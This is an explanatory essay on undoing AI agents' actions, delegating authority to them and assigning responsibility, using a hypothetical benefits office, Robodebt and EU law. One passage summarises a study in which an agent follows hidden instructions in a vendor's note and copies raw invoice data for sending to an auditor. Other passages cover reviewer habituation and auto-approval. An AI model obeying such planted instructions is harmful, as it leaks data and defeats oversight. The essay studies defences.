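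In a similar database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this also destroyed the new row, yet the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. An office that checks repairs only by comparing the result with the starting state would have counted this as a success.

For a payment, the office can use a conditional command, such as "set the amount to €180 if it is still zero". In the database tests, such commands restored the old value if nobody had changed it since, and otherwise kept the newer value. Waghmare and Sufi did not test simultaneous changes by two people.

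### Delayed execution

A delay gives the office time to correct a mistake before it does harm. The office could hold each refusal for ten days, keep paying in the meantime and write to tell the claimant what it intends to do. She could then point out the arrears before she lost any money. A silent delay would have helped much less, because nobody in the office knew about the mistake until she complained. If the refusal was right, ten more days of rent support would cost the office about €60. The same delay on a correct payment could leave a tenant in arrears, so delays suit refusals better than payments.

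A decision can go out of date while it waits to be carried out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the money goes out. The paper's controller stores the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission to pay if any of them changes, and checks again just before payment.

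Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 cases they wrote themselves. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect in a system that never rechecked its approvals, and one took effect under the controller. But the controller also sent more actions to a person, 14 out of 43 instead of 5. They accept that a simpler check at the moment of payment could catch many of the same changes.

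### Sagas

Some tasks involve several systems, and no single snapshot covers them all. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that it wouldn't hold up short transactions. Either every step finishes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed steps. A first payment to a new landlord might work like this.

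| Step | Compensation if the task fails later |
|---|---|
| Reserve €180 in the housing budget | Release the money |
| Mark the claim as approved | Reopen the claim |
| Pay the landlord | Ask the landlord to return the money |
| Write to the claimant | Phone her to correct the letter |

If the bank rejects the payment, the office reopens the claim and releases the money. But other staff can see each step as soon as it finishes, so a colleague may already have told the claimant that her claim was approved.

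At some point it makes more sense to finish a saga than to undo it. Microsoft calls this point the pivot, after which the system has to complete the remaining steps. In this example the pivot is the bank transfer, so the office should check the landlord's account before it pays. If the letter then fails to print, the office should print it again rather than reverse the payment.

Compensation often leaves traces. Reversing a bank payment, for example, restores the balance but leaves two transfers on record, according to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers. *Separating compensation concerns and programming them with compensating automata* (2012) notes that the bank may also charge a fee. Compensation can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* advises making each step safe to repeat.

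Several recent designs apply sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if the task goes wrong. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so the person who approves an action can see how the office would undo it.

The designs differ on what to do when they can't find a compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) assumes that the tool has no side effects, while Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognised tool as irreversible. The second assumption is much safer because some actions have no compensation, such as emailing a claimant's medical papers to her landlord.

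### Why restoring the agent is not enough

Many harnesses can save an agent's state at a checkpoint and restore it after a crash. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes this internal state from the state of the world. A harness can always restore the internal state by removing the latest part of the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. It can only partly restore the world, and how much depends on what the agent did. If the office returns the benefits agent to its state at 02:09, the agent's context no longer includes the refusal, but the payment is still zero.

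Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make matters worse, because the agent may repeat work it has already done. A payment can also go out twice without any checkpoint. If an agent pays a landlord €180 but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives an error and tries again, and the landlord gets €360. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, distinguishes what a tool returns to the agent from what the tool changes in outside systems. In this example, the tool returned an error although the first payment had gone through.

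The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference that the agent sends with each request. If the payment service has already made a payment under that key, it doesn't make another. Bhadane and colleagues use these keys but do not promise that every payment happens exactly once. Some outside services can't check a key, and the office would find any duplicate payments there only when it reconciled its accounts.

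The key also has to stay the same when the agent is restored from a checkpoint. If the agent generates a random key for each payment, it will generate a new one after the restoration, and the service will pay again. A key made from the claim number and the month would not change. The office would then need a separate key for a genuine second payment in that month, such as a correction.

### Five classes of action

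Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers.

| Class | Example in the benefits office | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a claim | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft after saving a copy | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
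| Compensable | Paying a landlord who has agreed to return overpayments | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can log in to the payment system | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| Irreversible | Sending medical papers to a landlord | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, the registry lists 57 per cent as irreversible. This is a count of tools, so it doesn't show how often agents do irreversible things.

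The protocol already lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and 118 of them, about a quarter, received a different class from the one in the registry. The existing labels cannot express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools differed. For 61 tools, the difference would affect whether the agent has to ask a person for approval. Only the registry would require approval for 20 of these, and only the existing labels would require it for the other 41.

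No independent reviewer has confirmed the registry, so nobody knows whether its labels or Sufi's later ratings are closer to the truth. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, but 139 of those ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable in the registry, only one kept that label after the review. Some of the disagreement came from an unclear rule about changes that also send someone a notification.

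A tool's name may not be enough to classify it as reversible or irreversible. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved plain text and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different approval rules would have paused it. A simple rule that requires approval before every change would have paused it 1,895 times in the 1,209 ordinary runs. The guard based on the new classes would have paused it 1,904 times, so it would not have reduced interruptions.

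The other 949 runs contained attacks, and the attacker achieved its goal in 47 of them. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of those 47 to a particular action. Their guard would have paused all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but the 11 extra cases depend entirely on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Nobody was there to answer the requests, so we can't tell from the replay whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

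### Robodebt

Repair is much harder when one mistake affects hundreds of thousands of people. From July 2015 to November 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. In the judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) explains that the scheme spread a person's taxed income evenly over a period and compared the average with what she had reported each fortnight.

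Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her pay over the year made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had reported no income. If she couldn't explain the difference, the government sent her a debt notice. The scheme mishandled irregular pay, as the benefits agent did in March.

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) gave the same figures when approving the first settlement and declared that debts based only on averaged tax data were invalid. The repair then came in stages.

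| Repair | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds and cancelled debts | Up to A$1.763 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million |
| First settlement, paid in 2022 | About A$112 million |
| Second settlement, approved in June 2026 | Up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs |

These amounts add up to about A$2.4 billion, the total cost given in TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. But about A$1 billion of that appears to be debts that people never paid, so the government is returning or paying out at most about A$1.4 billion. TRT World also reports that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but that is the amount it demanded.

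The second settlement was reached largely because new records became public. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, then released thousands of documents, which supported a claim that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. The additional compensation is more than four times the first settlement.

It is also slow. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government would normally tax such payments or claw some of them back, so the compensation also requires new laws, which the Department of Social Services promises in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt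 from tax*.

Refunds could not undo the worst of the harm. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021), Murphy said many people felt shame at being branded welfare cheats and some were driven to take their own lives. TRT World reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides. The second settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died because of a debt, but Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate.

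Much of this harm came after the fault was known. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had received legal advice against it. The Royal Commission concluded that it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, yet the government continued it for almost three more years.

### How much evidence an action needs

An institution should have better evidence before taking an action it can't undo. Bhadane and colleagues build this rule into their controller. If some doubt remains about whether the facts support a decision, a reversible action may go ahead under monitoring, but an irreversible one must go to a person.

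Robodebt shows why reversibility can't be the only test. The government could cancel the debts and refund the money, but people had already suffered by the time it did. An irreversible action can also be trivial, such as sending a letter with a spelling mistake. Waghmare and Sufi therefore keep severity separate from their reversibility classes.

The office can take account of both by asking how much harm would remain after it had repaired what it could. Let c be the chance that an action is right, G the gain if it is right, and L the harm that remains if it is wrong, including anything the claimant suffers while she waits. The action is worth taking if cG is greater than (1 − c)L, which means that

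c > L / (G + L)

Suppose a correct refusal saves the office €540 over three months. If the office would catch a mistake before the next payment, at a cost of €60 in staff time, refusing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 10 per cent. The law would rightly require a higher chance. If a mistake would make the claimant lose her home, and the office values that loss at €10,000, the chance must be above about 95 per cent. The payment system can reverse both refusals with the same command, so a rule based only on reversibility would require the same evidence for each.

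The formula treats each decision separately, but a faulty rule repeats the same mistake. The Australian government could have sent a few hundred notices and compared the averages with people's actual payslips before sending more.

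## Delegated authority that expires or is reviewed

An institution can put a time limit on any power it gives to software, so that someone has to review the results before renewing it. To make the delegation reviewable, the institution has to settle five terms in advance: the task, the limits, the duration, the evidence it must receive, and what happens if nobody renews the power. The benefits office could set out the agent's power to refuse renewals like this.

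| Term | The agent's power to refuse renewals |
|---|---|
| Task | Refuse a renewal when the claimant's normal wage is above the income limit |
| Limits | 25 refusals a day, and none where the payslip includes a one-off payment |
| Duration | 30 days |
| Evidence to be returned | Number of refusals, results of appeals, and 50 random cases that a caseworker has checked |
| If nobody renews it | Caseworkers decide the refusals, and rent payments continue |

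A short-lived token is not enough, because software can renew it without anyone deciding that the agent should keep its access.

### What happens if nobody renews

A missed review is usually easier to notice when a delegation lapses unless someone renews it. Suppose the claims manager forgets the renewal date. If the agent's power to refuse lapses, refusals pile up for caseworkers to handle, and she hears about it the same morning. If the power continues until someone ends it, a year may pass before she notices that nobody has checked it.

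A lapse can also do harm. If the power to pay rent expired because the treasurer was on holiday, tenants would miss their rent payments. For each power, the office should choose the default that would do less damage if nobody were paying attention. Here refusals should lapse, while payments should continue and the treasurer's deputy should get a warning.

If a delegated power lapses by default, someone has to renew it to keep it in force, but they may do so without reading anything. The office can make careless renewal harder by having its system reject any renewal that doesn't include the fifty checked cases.

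### A date, a trigger or every action

Darapaneni and colleagues describe three positions for a person overseeing an AI system. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" steps in when an exception occurs, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the benefits office, these correspond roughly to review before each action, review when a trigger occurs, and review on a set date.

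Checking all 50,000 claims a year for five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, the work of two or three caseworkers. If one claim in ten ends in a refusal or reduction, checking only those would take about 420 hours. The office could manage that, and these are the decisions that can lead to someone losing their home.

A trigger, such as a new model version, a rising error rate or a complaint, requires almost no work until it goes off. But some faults don't set it off. The March fault produced no error message, and nobody complained until June. Triggers can also go off by chance. Suppose claimants normally win 5 per cent of appeals, and the office suspends refusals in any month when they win more than one in ten. With ten appeals a month, claimants have a 9 per cent chance of winning two or more, so the office would suspend refusals about once a year even if nothing had changed. It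 could count appeals over a quarter instead, but it would then react later.

Review on a fixed date can find faults that nobody has complained about. The office then has to decide how often to do it.

### How often to review

Let c be the cost of a review, λ the chance per day that a fault begins, and d the loss for each day that nobody notices it. If the office reviews every T days, reviews cost c/T a day. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 days, and faults cost λdT/2 a day. The total daily cost is

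c/T + λdT/2

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose a review costs €900, a fault begins once every 500 days on average (λ = 0.002), and an unnoticed fault costs €1,000 a day. The best interval between reviews is √(1,800/2) = 30 days. Reviews and unnoticed faults then cost €30 a day each, €60 in total. Reviewing every 15 days or every 60 days would cost €75 a day, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough.

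The formula holds for rare faults that only a review can find. If claimants usually exposed a fault within a week, the office could review less often. If a new model version made faults ten times as likely for its first few weeks, the best interval would fall to about nine days, which is a good reason to shorten the agent's first term after an update.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer finds every fault. If she has a 50% chance of catching a fault at each review, the average fault lasts one and a half intervals. The best interval then falls to 17 days, and the daily cost rises from €60 to €104. If she would overlook the same fault every time, reviewing more often will not catch it.

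### Approvals that lapse when the facts change

An approval can go out of date long before the next review. Bhadane and colleagues designed a controller for this problem that separates an approval, the recorded decision, from an allowance, the permission to act on it now. If a fact or rule behind the decision changes, the approval stays on file but the allowance ends.

In one example, an insurer is deciding whether to cover a commercial property. Software finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, and an agent summarises them as "one material issue". A junior underwriter approves the policy from that summary, although a property of this value needs a senior's approval. A senior underwriter then examines all three exceptions and approves the policy. Before it takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth exception. The senior's approval was valid, but she had not considered the fourth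 exception, so the controller withdraws the allowance until someone does.

Rules can also change after an approval. If a caseworker approves a refusal on Monday under an income limit of €1,800, and the city raises the limit on Wednesday, the agent shouldn't carry out the refusal on Friday.

If every change cancelled an approval, staff would have to keep approving the same things. Bhadane and colleagues wrote five test cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. A version of the controller that reacted to any change made 74 new checks and cancelled five allowances unnecessarily. The version that reacted only to listed facts did neither. But someone has to write that list, and if they leave out a fact that matters, the old approval stays in force when that fact changes.

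### How well people review AI decisions

Every kind of review needs a person who notices mistakes, and people often trust software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An office that lets caseworkers approve a refusal with one click but makes them fill in a form to overturn it should therefore expect them to approve too many refusals.

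Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Green and Chen, who asked people to make pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Trained staff may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs.

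But experts may pay less attention over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The programmers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell.

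If the agents' code improved, the programmers were right to approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues could not measure the code's quality, but they suspect habituation, partly because approvals rose with each programmer's experience rather than with the calendar date. They suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. A user might approve a command to run a setup script without seeing what the script contains.

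### What helps reviewers catch mistakes

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so a reviewer can see the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from.

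Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
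| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests on the more informative screens, but they took longer and found the work harder. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals had a plausible range from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

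Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. A caseworker might do worse, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while she may see only one bad refusal in several hundred. The screen also depends on software to work out the consequence correctly, and in a separate test that software detected 89 per cent of 120 violations.

For the March refusal, a useful screen would have shown that the agent was stopping a rent payment because a payslip total included €860 of arrears. The caseworker could also make her own decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Explanations also reduce it if checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they can increase it. Deciding first takes longer, so the office might require it only for a random sample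 of cases.

The office can also measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by adding old cases with known mistakes to their queue, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a caseworker catches 30 of 50, the office knows it needs more frequent reviews or better screens.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the logging rules, these duties will not apply to systems such as the benefits agent before December 2027. Neither article sets the share of mistakes a reviewer must catch, so an office could arguably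 comply without measuring it.

### Laws with an end date

Legislatures also delegate power, and the same five terms can describe what they delegate. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission amend parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, within set criteria. This power lasts five years, and the Commission must report on it nine months before it ends. The power continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must also consider every year whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing.

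A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In 2001 the US Congress set an end date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Congress had held hearings and added some safeguards, so the high renewal rate does not prove that it failed to review the provisions. The other two lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate failed to agree. In Britain, Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent one in 2000.

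Few legislators want to be blamed for letting a terrorism law lapse, so we can't infer from these cases how often legislatures renew ordinary laws without scrutiny. The cases do show that an end date alone may not make a power temporary.

The definitions in a law can go out of date while the law is still in force. Winter and Bullock, who want governments to keep their options open on AI, give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, it would still have covered the most expensive models, but the legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover capable models that cost less to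 train.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. The EU AI Act does this only in part. The Commission's AI Office has wide discretion to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but it can't make the rules for those models apply to companies instead. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one, which would bring its own legal duties.

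An agency is less accountable to voters than a legislature, and it could use the same flexibility to exempt models that the legislature meant to cover. Winter and Bullock think California probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups that the bill would not affect them. A startup can plan around a fixed number more easily than around one that an agency may change.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

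Entrenchment means deliberately making a commitment hard to change. The case for it is that an institution that can easily revise a safeguard can also weaken it just when keeping it becomes burdensome.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

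Anthropic (2026) explained that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not show that it was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company alone.

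Williams and Freund give two more of Anthropic's reasons. If the company paused while its rivals continued, less responsible developers could take the lead. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to stop. A rigid commitment can therefore distort the evidence meant to trigger it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that withdrawing the pledge openly was better than breaking it quietly. But he argues that people had relied on it, partly because employees had described it as binding, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new emphasis on transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually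 without any single step causing alarm.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. It let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, and the company could also revise the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026.

In the terms of the benefits office, the old policy came closer to lapse by default, because development was supposed to stop unless the safeguards were ready. Under the new policy, development continues by default. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals it has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates, so outsiders can see what it has revised.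 But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could publish a report that finds the risk unacceptable and still justify releasing the model. They still think the change may turn out well, because the company kept its existing safeguards and will explain its decisions more fully.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down anyway. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. A company can evidently pause without a pledge, but outsiders could not have counted on it, and Anthropic can end the pause when it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced these steps, also proposed principles for legislation,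 which could hold Anthropic's competitors to the same rules.

An institution can keep some of the benefits of both approaches by making a safeguard easier to strengthen than to weaken. In the benefits office, the claims manager could lower the agent's daily limit on refusals at once, but would need a second signature, a published reason and a month's notice to raise it. The office would have to work out which direction is safer for each power, because a lower limit on payments looks cautious but may leave a tenant unable to pay rent.

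## Who is responsible for what

A rule requiring a second signature protects the benefits office only if a particular person has the duty to sign or refuse. Offices usually name someone "responsible" for a system, but that can mean doing the task, answering for it, paying for the harm it causes, or having the power to stop and correct it. A person can be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in the others.

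Suppose the city's register of AI systems names the claims manager as the person responsible for the benefits agent, which assesses renewals. When the wrongly refused claimant complains in June, the manager has to explain the refusal to her and to the city council, and the city pays the missing rent and the late fee. But only the IT department can withdraw the agent's permissions, and it takes a week to process a request, during which the manager is responsible for refusals she can't prevent.

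The office can check her position by asking her to suspend refusals on an ordinary Tuesday and timing how long it takes.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the March case, one official defined the monthly wage as the total on the payslip, the supplier's engineer tested the agent only on people with regular pay, and the manager dropped routine checks to clear a backlog. Each can blame the other two. Thompson still held officials responsible for their own contributions unless they acted under compulsion or in unavoidable ignorance.

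The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996 and added three more obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Chains of AI agents make it even harder to identify who is responsible because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a log may name only the last agent in the chain. A similar problem arises among people in financial firms, which, according to Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation*, typically split accountability for AI, and access to its data, among departments such as technology, operations, compliance and risk.

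Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if she knows enough about how it will behave and can control it. If a machine keeps learning after release, its makers and operator may be unable to predict what it does, so it would be unfair to blame them.

Some philosophers reply that the gap comes from human choices. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people decide whether to build and use machines that nobody can answer for, and can arrange their practices differently. The office may not have been able to predict the March refusal, but it could have known that it was letting software refuse claims without a check. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the gap into several, including one about blame and one about officials' duty to explain decisions to the public, because a remedy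 for one may not help with the others.

Matthias's argument is most convincing about blame. An institution can still decide in advance who will pay and who can switch the system off, since neither requires anyone to have been at fault. The argument also does not apply to every mistake an AI system makes. For example, someone could have tested the agent on a payslip with arrears, which is an ordinary document.

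When responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

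A caseworker who has two minutes to approve each refusal is in a similar position. The office can truthfully say that a person checked every case, and she will be blamed for the mistakes she missed. But if the screen showed the arrears and she had ten minutes to read it, she should be held responsible for her check.

### A responsibility table for the benefits office

The office and its supplier share responsibility for the agent, so the office's table has to include both.

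| Party | Does | Answers for | Pays for | Can stop or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Maintains the model and harness | Faults in either | Losses its faults cause, as far as contract and law require | Can restore an earlier version |
| Benefits office (deployer) | Decides claims | Its choice to use the agent, and every refusal | Missing rent and late fees | Can stop using the system |
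| Claims manager | Sets limits and reads reports | How the agent handles renewals | Nothing, unless she hides a fault | Can suspend refusals the same day |
| Caseworker | Checks refusals | Her own checks | Nothing | Can overturn any single refusal |
| Outside auditor | Tests the office's claims | Her verdict | Losses from a careless audit | Nothing |

The auditor has no power to stop the agent, because if she did, she would later have to audit her own decision. The manager therefore has to act on her verdict.

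The office also has to decide who acts when something happens.

| Event | Who notices | Who stops it | Who tells others | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Supplier, 30 days ahead | Manager, by rejecting the update | Manager tells caseworkers and the auditor | Supplier restores the old version |
| Wrong refusal | Caseworker | Manager, by suspending similar refusals | Manager tells the supplier and other affected claimants | Caseworker restarts payments, treasurer pays losses |
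| Data leak | Supplier's security team | Manager, by withdrawing the permission to send | Data-protection officer tells the regulator and claimants | Office compensates, supplier fixes the fault |

Each job has a single owner, so that nobody can leave it to someone else. Infosecurity Magazine similarly recommends a named owner for each kind of evidence about an agent, since one team may manage its identity and another its logs. Each owner also needs a deputy, and the office needs to give the owner the means to do the job. For example, a caseworker can't notice wrong refusals if she sees only the claims that people appeal.

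Under EU data-protection law, the office must normally report a leak of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to the affected people is high, the office must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier that processes data for the office must alert the office without undue delay, but the law doesn't specify a number of hours, so the contract should set a deadline in hours.

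### When the supplier changes the model

A new version can change which party causes a fault, even if nobody in the office does anything. The manager may have tested version 4 carefully, but her tests are little evidence of how version 5 will behave. If the supplier installs version 5 overnight and tells nobody, she is accountable for a system she has never examined.

She could keep 200 old claims with known correct answers, including some with irregular pay, and run each new version on them before accepting it. If eight decisions changed and a caseworker found that five were worse, she would have good grounds to reject the update. To do this, she needs advance notice and needs the supplier to keep the old version running for a period. The contract should also make the supplier pay for faults it introduces without notice.

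In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published the results of its work with about 140 firms. Firms found it hard to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). Guidance the FCA published in October recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

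### Providers and deployers in EU law

The EU AI Act gives most duties for a high-risk system to its provider, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.

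Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider. The city becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system, meaning it makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

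Of these, the last is the one an office is most likely to do by accident. If a caseworker starts using a general chatbot to decide who is eligible for rent support, the city may take on all of a provider's duties without noticing. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. These duties, too, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

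The EU AI Act has many provisions on detecting problems, stopping systems and reporting incidents, but it does not entitle a claimant to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive might, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

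This is hard to prove about software that the claimant can't inspect. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, even if an earlier version worked well.

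But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so the claimant could not use it to recover three months' rent and a late fee. She might have a claim if losing her home caused a medically recognised psychiatric illness. To recover the money itself, she depends on the office's own remedies or on national law.

### Senior managers in British finance

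British financial regulation tries to make the person accountable for an activity take charge of it. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a firm must record what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her personally, but it has to show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

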